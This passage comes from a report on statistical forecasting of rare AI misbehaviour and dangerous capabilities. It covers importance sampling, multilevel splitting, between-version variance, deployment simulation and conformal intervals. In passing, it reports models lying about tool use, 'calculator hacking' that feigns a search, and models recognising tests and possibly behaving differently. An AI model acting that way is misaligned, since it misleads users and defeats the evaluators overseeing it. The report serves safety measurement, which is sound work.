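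Angell and colleagues reduce this error with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They then sample k answers from the copy and correct for the change:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The probability of the answer x_i is p(x_i) under the original model and q(x_i) under the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success.

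The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to verify much smaller probabilities such as 5 in a trillion.

The correction is unbiased, but any single estimate can be badly wrong if the copy rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give. Most such estimates are too low, and a few are far too high. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well various methods reproduce a small model's own rare answers, using a billion ordinary responses for comparison. No method was accurate while using little compute. Prompting and activation steering stopped improving after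 about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour took about a million runs to match them, and it requires first finding those rare examples by ordinary sampling.

Importance sampling also does little to reduce the error in the fitted line. It measures each query's elicitation probability more precisely, but a slope fitted to ten precise scores from 1,000 queries is still uncertain. Angell and colleagues successfully forecast the risk from unseen queries, but they used 30% of their rewritten requests as the test and 70% as the deployment, so the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. They also split the rewrites at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups.

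Importance sampling with a steered copy requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, which needs only the model's answers. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be increasingly severe events, such as answers longer than 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The chance of the most severe event is

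P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1)).

This resembles the milestone method for long tasks, except that here no alternative route can make the formula wrong, because any answer that reaches 4,000 tokens must first pass 2,000.

RARETRAP first samples random prompts and keeps those with the most severe answers. It makes small changes to the kept prompts, rejects any whose answers fall below the current severity threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each time, four rounds are enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. With 100 prompts per round, the standard error would be 60% of the estimate if the prompts were independent, and it is somewhat larger because later prompts resemble the ones they came from. With the same total of 400 prompts sampled at random, the standard error would be about 500%.

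Eshra and colleagues used RARETRAP to estimate how often ten open-weight models give extremely long or repetitive answers. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method relies on a graded measure of severity, such as length. For behaviour that either happens or doesn't, such as an attempt to hack a website, the evaluator would first have to invent a measure of how close the model came to doing it.

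The prompts also differ from those of real users. RARETRAP uses a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimated probabilities vary substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as reference measures for comparing models, rather than as rates to expect in use.

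## Do trials on one model version support a forecast for the next?

Trials on one model version support a forecast for the next only if the evaluator also knows roughly how much success rates change between versions, and the evaluator can't learn that from more trials on the old version.

### Two levels of exchangeability

Ten attempts by one model version are plausibly exchangeable, so a single success rate can describe them all. Whether versions are exchangeable is a separate judgement. If they are, the order of release carries no information, and a forecaster can treat the next version's rate as another draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Even a thousand exchangeable trials on one version measure only one draw from that distribution.

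A two-level model keeps these apart. At the lower level, trials vary by chance around their version's success rate. At the upper level, the rate itself varies between versions. In the simplest form, the new version's rate equals the old version's rate p plus a change that averages zero and has variance ω², the between-version variance. If n trials on the old version provide the forecast for m trials on the new one, the variance of the forecast's error is

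m p(1 − p) + (m²/n) p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ω².

The first two terms are outcome noise and estimation error, as before. The third doesn't contain n, so running more trials on the old version doesn't change it. It is zero when m is 1, because the chance of success on a single attempt depends only on the average rate.

Suppose the old version succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, and that rates typically change by 20 percentage points between versions, so ω is 0.2. For the next ten trials, the three terms are 2.1, 2.1 and 3.6, and the forecast's standard deviation is 2.8 successes. With 1,000 trials on the old version instead of ten, the standard deviation would still be 2.4.

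The model also shows how much the old trials are worth. As evidence about the new version's rate, they are equivalent to roughly

p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)/n + ω²]

trials on the new version itself. In the example, ten old trials are worth 3.4 new ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about five.

### Six successes after three

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview on the same range, The Last Ones. It reports 6 successes in 10 attempts, up from 3 in 10 for the first checkpoint. Six is above the plug-in forecast's 95% upper bound of five but within the beta-binomial bound of seven. This doesn't validate the correction, because the beta-binomial forecast was for further attempts by the first checkpoint.

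The result is almost as likely under one explanation as under the other, so the counts can't distinguish them. If the success rate stayed the same, the beta-binomial probability of exactly six successes is 7.1%. If the new checkpoint's rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the old rate was, the probability is 9.1%. AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

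The second range adds some evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office-computing sections. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives it nine of the twelve successes on the two ranges. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, two equally capable checkpoints would produce a split at least that favourable to the newer one only about 3% of the time. A real improvement is therefore a better explanation than chance, though its size is very uncertain.

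Allowing for a typical change of 20 points would have put the probability of six or more successes on The Last Ones at about 22%, compared with 13% from the beta-binomial forecast and 5% from the plug-in forecast. The 95% upper bound would have been eight successes. But the 20-point figure is an assumption, and a single pair of checkpoints is weak evidence for or against it.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners. A forecast based on the first published result would have used the wrong checkpoint to predict what those partners could do, even though the two shared a name.

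The record for GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card reports 1 success in 10 attempts on a range that matches The Last Ones, The Decoder reported 2 in 10 soon after, and AISI's later post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the difference. If these were three separate batches with a true success rate of 20%, all three counts would fall from 1 to 3 46% of the time, so chance alone could explain the differences.

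Something else seems to have changed as well. OpenAI had supplied two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer requests. GPT-5.5's score on AISI's expert-level tasks also rose from 66.7% in the system card to 71.4% in The Decoder's report, while GPT-5.4's score stayed at 52.4%. In describing AISI's later chart, The Decoder names the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber. Without a record of which checkpoint produced each count, a reader can't tell whether to pool the runs or treat them as results from different versions.

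### Running the new version on old conversations

A developer can avoid much of the problem by testing the new version before release, under conditions close to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI randomly samples user messages from ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information. It cuts off each conversation after the sampled message and has the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

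The method covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. GPT-5 labels each reply. After a model's release, GPT-5 labels a sample of real replies in the same way, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the outcome. They used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with file attachments and software that calls the model directly, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

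The researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with simply assuming that each misbehaviour would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2. Their main test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test showed no gain over assuming the previous rate (p = 0.66).

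That average depends heavily on a few categories. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 replies, the previous rate was 65 and the outcome was 207. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127, the previous rate was 268 and the outcome was 322. Without the fabricated-facts category, the average would have favoured the simulation. The researchers had mistakenly recorded the previous rate for that category as 74. They corrected the error after seeing the outcomes and reported the corrected result, which was less favourable to their method.

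The simulation did better when rates changed substantially. In the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it had a smaller error in eight than assuming the previous rate would hold. In the other nine categories, it had a smaller error in only three, as one would expect, since assuming no change works well when little changes. But a developer wants a forecast mainly for cases where the rate does change.

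Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least that size. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, it got 92% right, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

### How much rates changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

The published rates also allow a rough estimate of between-version variance. Across the 20 categories, the typical change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was a factor of 2.1, measured as the root mean square on a log scale. Removing sampling error lowers that to about two. If changes on the log scale follow a bell curve, a developer who knew a GPT-5.2 rate exactly would still need a 95% range for the GPT-5.4 rate that runs from a quarter of the GPT-5.2 rate to four times it.

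Estimation error is small compared with the variation between versions. GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies, or about 36 cases in 200,000 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 13 to 25 per 100,000. Testing ten times as many conversations would narrow this interval by about two thirds, but it would narrow the forecast range for the next version by only about 2% on the log scale.

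This estimate comes from one pair of models and treats the changes in different categories as draws from a common distribution. It also includes changes in what users asked and in OpenAI's instructions to the model. Such changes matter even when the weights stay the same. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, but in the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger.

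### A miss by a factor of 21

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast.

Estimation error from the small number of cases can't explain a miss of this size. If the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, it corresponds to three observed cases, which give a 95% Jeffreys interval from about 0.4 to 4 per 100,000. The outcome was almost nine times the upper end.

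Williams and colleagues traced their errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gives two comparisons:

- The rate in the second simulation against the real rate, with similar conversations in both. Any gap comes from differences between the test environment and the real product.
- The first simulation against the second, with the same model and test environment. Any gap comes from changes in what users were asking.

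The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT. The two errors can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't show that either was small.

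Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that change. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past tool results. A judge model shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

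The realism also helps because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified about 99% or more of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

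Outside evaluators can't sample private conversations, so the researchers also tried the public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat were still right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, a little better than chance.

Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations may also never trigger a failure that depends on something only the new model can do.

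### A line through three models

OpenAI's standard tests measure how often a model misbehaves on difficult prompts, which is far more often than in ordinary use. To forecast GPT-5.4's rate in ordinary use from these tests, Williams and colleagues used data from three earlier models. For each category, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the rate in ordinary use to the logarithm of the test result. The figures for hateful content are as follows.

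| Model | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 (known only after release) |

The line through the first three models has a slope of 0.16, so doubling the test result raises the forecast by only 12%. For GPT-5.4, the line gives a forecast of about 19 per 100,000, about half the actual rate. The researchers got 18.6 because they used exact counts and added half a case to each.

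The line originally gave only point estimates, but the same data can also supply an interval. The logarithms of the three real rates scatter around the line with an estimated standard deviation of 0.82. A plug-in 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations above and below the point estimate on the log scale, which gives a range of about 4 to 96 per 100,000.

The correction that weather forecasters use for a fitted line makes the interval much wider. GPT-5.4's test result is close to the average of the other three, so uncertainty about the slope adds little, and the correction multiplies the variance by only 1.36. But fitting two parameters to three points leaves one degree of freedom, so a 95% interval based on the t distribution extends 12.7 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.96.

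| Stated probability | Plug-in interval per 100,000 | Corrected interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 to 33 | 7 to 50 |
| 80% | 7 to 55 | 1 to 370 |
| 95% | 4 to 96 | 0.0001 to more than 100,000 |

The corrected 95% interval runs from one reply in a billion to more than 100% of replies, so it excludes no plausible outcome. Three models can't support a 95% interval of this kind without further assumptions. The plug-in interval contained the outcome, but under the line's assumptions, intervals calculated this way would contain the outcome only 66% of the time.

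In other categories, forecasts further from the data were too low. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, while the earlier models had failed on 8% to 16% of them. Extending the line that far gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier models had test results of zero, so they differed only because of the half case the researchers added and the number of prompts. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, and the real rate was 4.6.

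A developer could improve the forecast by fitting all the categories together, just as one can pool tasks with five trials each, since changes in one category give some idea of how large changes in another are likely to be. This would help estimate the size of the scatter, but a change that affects every category in one release, such as a new safety filter, would still count as a single observation.

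### What weather services do after an upgrade

Weather services have the same difficulty each time they upgrade a model. Some use a rolling window of recent forecasts, while others run the new model on past dates to produce reforecasts. Reforecasts provide more examples of rare weather than a short window can. ECMWF and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of them every week (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019, *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*).

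Demaeyer and Vannitsem tried a third approach, which calculates how the correction should change when the forecasting model changes. They used a simplified model of the atmosphere in place of the real one, and two imperfect versions of it as the old and new forecasting models. The versions differed slightly in friction or in how fast the air lost heat. This small difference made the old correction fail completely on the new model.

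The researchers then used response theory, a branch of physics that predicts how a small change in a system's equations shifts its averages. For forecasts up to four days ahead, the resulting correction was almost as good as one fitted to the new model's own forecasts. But an ordinary correction fitted to just 20 runs of the new model was also almost as good, and the researchers concede that their method can't really compete with it in their simplified setting.

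The method also needs an equation for the change, and AI evaluators have no formula for calculating the success rate after a round of further training. The result for 20 runs is therefore more useful to them. That result doesn't mean that 20 trials are always enough, because an average temperature is much easier to estimate than the rate of a rare failure.

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020, *Remember the past*) found that old data can still be worth keeping. They corrected temperature forecasts across central Europe with NGR and compared a rolling window of recent days with three alternatives, two of which also used data from earlier years. The methods that used several years of data usually did better, even across a change in ECMWF's model. Lang and colleagues conclude that the extra data reduced estimation error by more than the outdated cases increased bias. Siegert and colleagues instead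 preferred a 50-day window for New York, but they compared only windows of the most recent days, so they couldn't select the same season from several years.

A simple rule reconciles the weather results. Suppose an evaluator has n trials on the old version and k on the new one, and each trial has variance v. Pooling them all gives a more accurate estimate of the new rate than using the new trials alone if the true change is smaller than

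√[v(1/n + 1/k)].

With ten trials on each version and a success rate near 30%, pooling the two versions' trials helps if their rates differ by less than about 20 percentage points. With 100 trials on each, the limit is about six points. Demaeyer and Vannitsem fitted their old correction to a million simulated forecasts, so there was almost no estimation error for pooling to reduce, and any change was harmful. Real weather records are shorter and noisier, so a slightly outdated case is more useful there.

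The evaluator doesn't know the true change. Giving old trials less weight is a compromise, and the two-level model sets that weight if someone can estimate ω.

### Prediction intervals without exchangeability

Conformal prediction builds intervals without assuming a particular distribution. The forecaster makes a prediction for each of several past cases not used to fit the model, then ranks the errors by size. For a 90% interval with 19 past cases, the 18th smallest error becomes the margin on each side of the new prediction. If the 19 past cases and the new one are exchangeable, the interval contains the new outcome at least 90% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for AISI's shaded band.

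Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extend the method to cases that aren't exchangeable. The forecaster gives each past case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that are more likely to resemble the new one, and uses the weighted ranking to set the margin. They prove that the loss of coverage is at most

Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

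Here d_i measures how much the probabilities of the whole data set would change if case i and the new case swapped places. It is zero if the cases are exchangeable, so weighting does not reduce coverage when nothing has changed. For independent cases, d_i is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the two cases' distributions. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event.

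Suppose an evaluator has 100 runs of an old version and 20 of a new one, and wants to predict how many steps the new version will complete on a cyber range. If the total variation distance between versions is 0.3, d_i is at most 0.51 for the old runs and zero for the new ones. With equal weights, coverage could be up to 42 percentage points below the target. Giving each old run a tenth of the weight of a new run reduces the maximum shortfall to 16 points. Ignoring the old runs removes the shortfall but leaves only 20 runs to set the margin.

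Weighting helps only if some of the trials come from the new version or something close to it. A 90% interval has a finite margin only if the weights add up to at least nine. If every trial comes from the old version, any weights that meet this condition leave a possible loss of at least 46 points in the example. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case that bears no resemblance to the past data.

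The forecaster must also choose the weights without looking at the outcomes. A common choice gives each trial 95% of the weight of the trial after it. If k trials have followed the latest change, the loss of coverage is at most 0.95^k, which is about 60 percentage points after ten trials and 8 points after 50. Coverage can even rise if the new version is more predictable than the old one.

In simulations by Barber and colleagues with 2,000 cases and two sudden changes, ordinary conformal intervals had 83.5% coverage instead of the intended 90%, with steep drops after each change. Giving recent cases more weight when computing the intervals raised coverage to 88.4%. Giving them more weight in fitting the model as well raised it to 90.6% and made the intervals about a third narrower than the ordinary ones. However, the simulations had at least 500 cases between changes, and an AI evaluator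 might have ten.

The guarantee is least useful for rare events. If coverage falls by five percentage points, an interval designed to miss 1% of outcomes misses 6%, six times as many.

### When versions follow a trend

If versions are exchangeable, the ranking argument applies to them as it does to trials. The next version's rate then falls between the lowest and highest of k earlier rates with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1). That probability is 50% with three earlier versions and reaches 90% with 19. GPT-5.4's rate for hateful content was 39.0, just above the three earlier models' range of 11.4 to 38.0.

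For dangerous abilities, even this modest assurance fails, because newer versions tend to be more capable. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed in the 32-step corporate network scenario rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each generation did better than the one before. If the seven models were exchangeable, they would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of improving in exactly the order of their release.

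An average of past versions would therefore be too low, and the natural response is to fit a trend. But the next version always lies beyond the end of the data, where uncertainty about the slope is largest. For k equally spaced versions and a straight line, the variance factor for the next version is

1 + 1/k + 3(k + 1)/[k(k − 1)].

The table combines this factor with the t distribution, assuming that the versions scatter independently around the line with normal errors.

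| Earlier versions | Width of the corrected 95% interval compared with the plug-in one | Actual coverage of the plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.8 times | 52% |
| 5 | 2.4 times | 73% |
| 7 | 1.7 times | 81% |
| 10 | 1.4 times | 86% |
| 20 | 1.2 times | 91% |

More trials per version would make each point more precise, but only more versions can add degrees of freedom. By the time there are 20 comparable versions, the earliest are probably too old to lie on the same line.

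AISI's estimates of progress illustrate this. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. To check whether the later estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend.

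Leaving out one model at a time shows how much the fit depends on each model, but the resulting range is usually much narrower than the uncertainty in the fit. For a simple average of seven values, the standard error is more than twice the standard deviation of the seven leave-one-out averages. A forecast also needs to account for the scatter of new models around the trend, which neither figure includes. AISI says that its curve isn't a prediction, and that the two new models could be an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

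Climate forecasters meet the same trade-off when a model's errors change over time. Pasternack, Bhend and colleagues (2018), in *Parametric decadal climate forecast recalibration (DeFoReSt 1.0)*, corrected ten-year temperature forecasts using about 40 starting years. They let the correction vary with both the starting year and the number of years ahead, which required 22 coefficients. To limit complexity, they allowed only a straight-line change with the starting year, and they describe such choices as subjective. Each extra coefficient can remove an error that a simpler correction would leave, but it also adds estimation error. Three or seven AI models are hardly enough to estimate a slope.

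## Could anyone tell whether the reported intervals are too narrow?

Evaluators could find out whether their intervals are too narrow, but only for outcomes that are common and harmless enough to count. They can't check an interval for the success rate directly, because nobody observes the true rate outside simulations like those of Bowyer and colleagues. A predictive interval is easier to check, because evaluators can eventually see whether the outcome falls inside it.

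### How many outcomes a test takes

The forecaster has to state the interval before seeing the outcome. Otherwise, a forecaster who sees six successes in ten trials can choose the Jeffreys upper bound of seven over the plug-in bound of five, which would have missed. Weather forecasters can test their intervals on archives instead of waiting for new outcomes. Siegert and colleagues corrected each Canadian forecast using only the information available when it was issued, so they could test 20 years of forecasts at once.

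A single miss proves little, because a correct 90% interval misses one outcome in ten. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish the 81% coverage of the Canadian plug-in intervals from the intended 90%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shortfall, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent outcomes required is about

n = {[1.96 √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 √(0.81 × 0.19)] / (0.90 − 0.81)}² ≈ 104.

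The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 20 outcomes, the evaluator would need at least five misses to call the interval too narrow, and an interval with 81% coverage would produce that many misses only 33% of the time.

Large shortfalls are much easier to detect. The table applies the same standard to the plug-in intervals from the start of the report, using an exact calculation for the last row.

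| 90% interval | Actual coverage | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, one tenth as many future trials as past ones | 88.3% | 2,600 |
| Canadian temperatures, plug-in | 81% | 104 |
| Plug-in, equally many future trials | 75.5% | 43 |
| Plug-in, ten times as many future trials | 38% | 6 |

Intervals for rare events take more outcomes to test. In an earlier example, outcomes should exceed a threshold 1% of the time but actually exceed it 2.7% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 380 outcomes.

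### Why AI forecasts provide so few

The outcomes also have to be independent, and AI results rarely are. OpenAI's registered forecasts cover 20 kinds of misbehaviour per release, and one mistake in the test environment can spoil many of them together. Five releases would provide nearly enough outcomes if misses were independent. If misses within a release have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the test needs about 25 releases. It would need 21 even if each release covered unlimited categories.

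Large collections of test results have the same weakness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from a public leaderboard. The runs covered only 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions, and each benchmark used only two or three of the scaffolds. The paper measured how reliably the results rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097, because the rankings also depend on the scaffold. A forecast for a new scaffold can therefore be based on at most 13 earlier scaffolds, however many runs there are.

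Using the same AI judge in testing and after release can also hide errors. If it overlooks half of the dangerous replies each time, the forecast will match the recorded outcome even though both understate the risk.

A developer can't responsibly test a forecast of the worst harms, such as successful attacks on power grids, by releasing the model and counting the attacks. The test has to use something less harmful, such as attacks on a simulated network, and a good result then shows only that the forecasting method works there.

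### Tests that evaluators could run now

The simplest test is to repeat a small evaluation on a fixed model. Testing whether ten trials on The Last Ones can forecast the next ten would take 20 runs per forecast, or 2,080 runs for 104 forecasts, which would cost about $177,000 at $85 a run. Cheaper tasks would do for most purposes because the statistics are the same, and simulations can check the arithmetic for almost nothing. Real runs are needed to check whether the trials are exchangeable. They might not be if, for example, a provider changes how it runs the model halfway through.

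Researchers have already collected suitable data. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts at software tasks by three models with two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes that study's design as ten runs of each of six configurations at two temperatures (settings for how random a model's answers are), on 500 tasks. Pairing the runs and using one in each pair to forecast the other would give 60 separate tests, more than the 43 needed to detect that a plug-in interval with 75.5% coverage is too narrow.

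A plug-in interval ignores estimation error, but it might still pass that test if it also overstates outcome noise. For a score near 50% on 500 tasks, a binomial forecast assumes that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Suppose half the variance in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. Those differences stay the same when the model repeats the tasks, so the true standard deviation is only 1.6 points. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which matches the forecast because the two errors cancel. With 500 new tasks they would not cancel, and the interval would be too narrow.

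The other way to check is to hide part of a large set of trials and forecast it from the rest. In their study of repeated attacks, Feng and colleagues recorded 10,000 attempts at each harmful request. Splitting these into groups of 110 would allow 90 tests per request, each using ten attempts to forecast the next hundred. If plug-in coverage is as low as 38%, about six tests would be enough to show that the intervals are too narrow.

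If the evaluator hides randomly chosen trials, those trials are exchangeable with the rest, so the test can't detect a change over time. Hiding the latest trials, or a whole model version, is a harder test and closer to real forecasting. Hardy and colleagues did this with benchmarks, leaving four out of their analysis and checking whether their estimates of model ability matched the results on those four.

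### Scoring a forecast when the outcome is in the tail

A forecast of "between zero and ten successes in ten trials" has full coverage because it includes every possible outcome, but it is useless. The Ignorance score penalises forecasts that are too vague. The table gives this score for two forecasts made after three successes in ten trials, where lower is better.

| Successes in the next ten | Plug-in score | Beta-binomial score (Jeffreys) |
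|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 6 | 4.8 bits | 3.8 bits |
| 8 | 9.4 bits | 6.0 bits |

The narrow plug-in forecast scores half a bit better than the wider forecast when the outcome is typical. But it gives eight successes a probability of 0.14%, compared with 1.5% for the wider forecast, so it scores 3.4 bits worse if eight occur. It would take seven typical outcomes to make up for one such loss. After ten failures, the plug-in forecast gives any success zero probability, so a single success makes its score infinitely bad.

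Comparing forecasts by score still takes many evaluations. If the Jeffreys distribution correctly describes the true rates, the wider forecast scores better by an average of only 0.17 bits, and it would take roughly 200 such evaluations to show that this advantage is real. Checking the coverage of the plug-in range of one to five successes would take about 50. An evaluator who only suspects that intervals are too narrow should first count how often results fall outside them, then use scores to choose between methods that pass that check.

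### What official guidance asks for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is report AI 800-3 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of a similar kind. It tests statistical methods for both on results from 22 models and three benchmarks.

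NIST's summary of the report presents 95% confidence intervals for each kind of accuracy. The textbook interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it treats differences between questions as noise even though the questions are fixed. The summary recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions. It does not describe any forecasts of future outcomes.

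Generalized accuracy is a rate, even though it concerns questions that the model hasn't seen, so its interval leaves out outcome noise. Adding that noise takes little work. Longjohn and colleagues note that once a Bayesian analysis has produced samples of the success rates, the evaluator can simulate future results from them.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly advises evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. The guidance also calls preregistration best practice. This would help with stating forecasts in advance, though it means agreeing on the experiments beforehand rather than predicting their results. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents or the interpretation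 of results, where safety forecasts matter most.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The chapter lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power as example ways to show that a test is sound. It sets no minimum number of trials and does not require an interval for the success rate.

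It does require one kind of forecast. For each major risk with defined tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

| Document | Interval for the rate | Forecast of future outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-3 | Yes, for two kinds of accuracy | None in NIST's summary |
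| International Network guidance | Yes, or a standard error | None |
| EU chapter | Not required | Only of when models will reach a higher risk tier |

The EU forecasts could in principle be tested, but there will be few of them. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider, and its chairs assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. One round would therefore produce about 20 to 60 forecasts for the named risks, and these forecasts would all depend on the same pace of AI progress.

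Another provision, which could matter more, requires companies to add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which nobody can know without comparing old forecasts with what happened. The records should exist, because companies must keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and records of serious incidents for at least five. But companies don't have to state, before release, how many incidents they expect.

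### Would wider intervals change a decision?

Suppose a company will release a model only if there is at least a 95% chance that the next 100 risky requests will produce five or fewer incidents. In testing, the model behaves dangerously in 1 of 50 trials. The plug-in forecast gives a 1.5% chance of more than five incidents and a 95% upper bound of five, so the model passes. The Jeffreys prior raises that chance to 16% and the upper bound to nine, so the model fails. The Haldane prior keeps the expected rate at 2% but still gives an 8.7% chance of more than five incidents, so the model would fail under that prior too.

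With 50 trials, a model passes the plug-in rule if it has at most one incident, but passes the Jeffreys rule only if it has none. Whether the stricter Jeffreys rule is better depends on how often each rule gives the wrong result.

| True incident rate | Meets the standard? | Passes plug-in rule | Passes Jeffreys rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 91% | 61% |
| 2% | Yes | 74% | 36% |
| 5% | No | 28% | 8% |

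The Jeffreys rule stops most of the unsafe models that the plug-in rule would let through, but it also holds back almost two thirds of the models with a 2% rate, which meet the standard. If models with rates of 2% and 5% were equally common, the Jeffreys rule would be the better choice only if releasing an unsafe model did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as holding back an acceptable one. That condition is easily met when the risk is help with cyberattacks, but less easily when it is mildly offensive replies.

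### The case against caution

More testing reduces both kinds of mistake, but it takes money and time. A model with an observed rate of 2% would pass the Jeffreys rule after 5 incidents in 250 trials, five times as many trials as in the example. A company or institute that can afford only ten trials could never get a model to pass, because even ten trials without an incident leave a 28% chance of more than five incidents in the next hundred requests.

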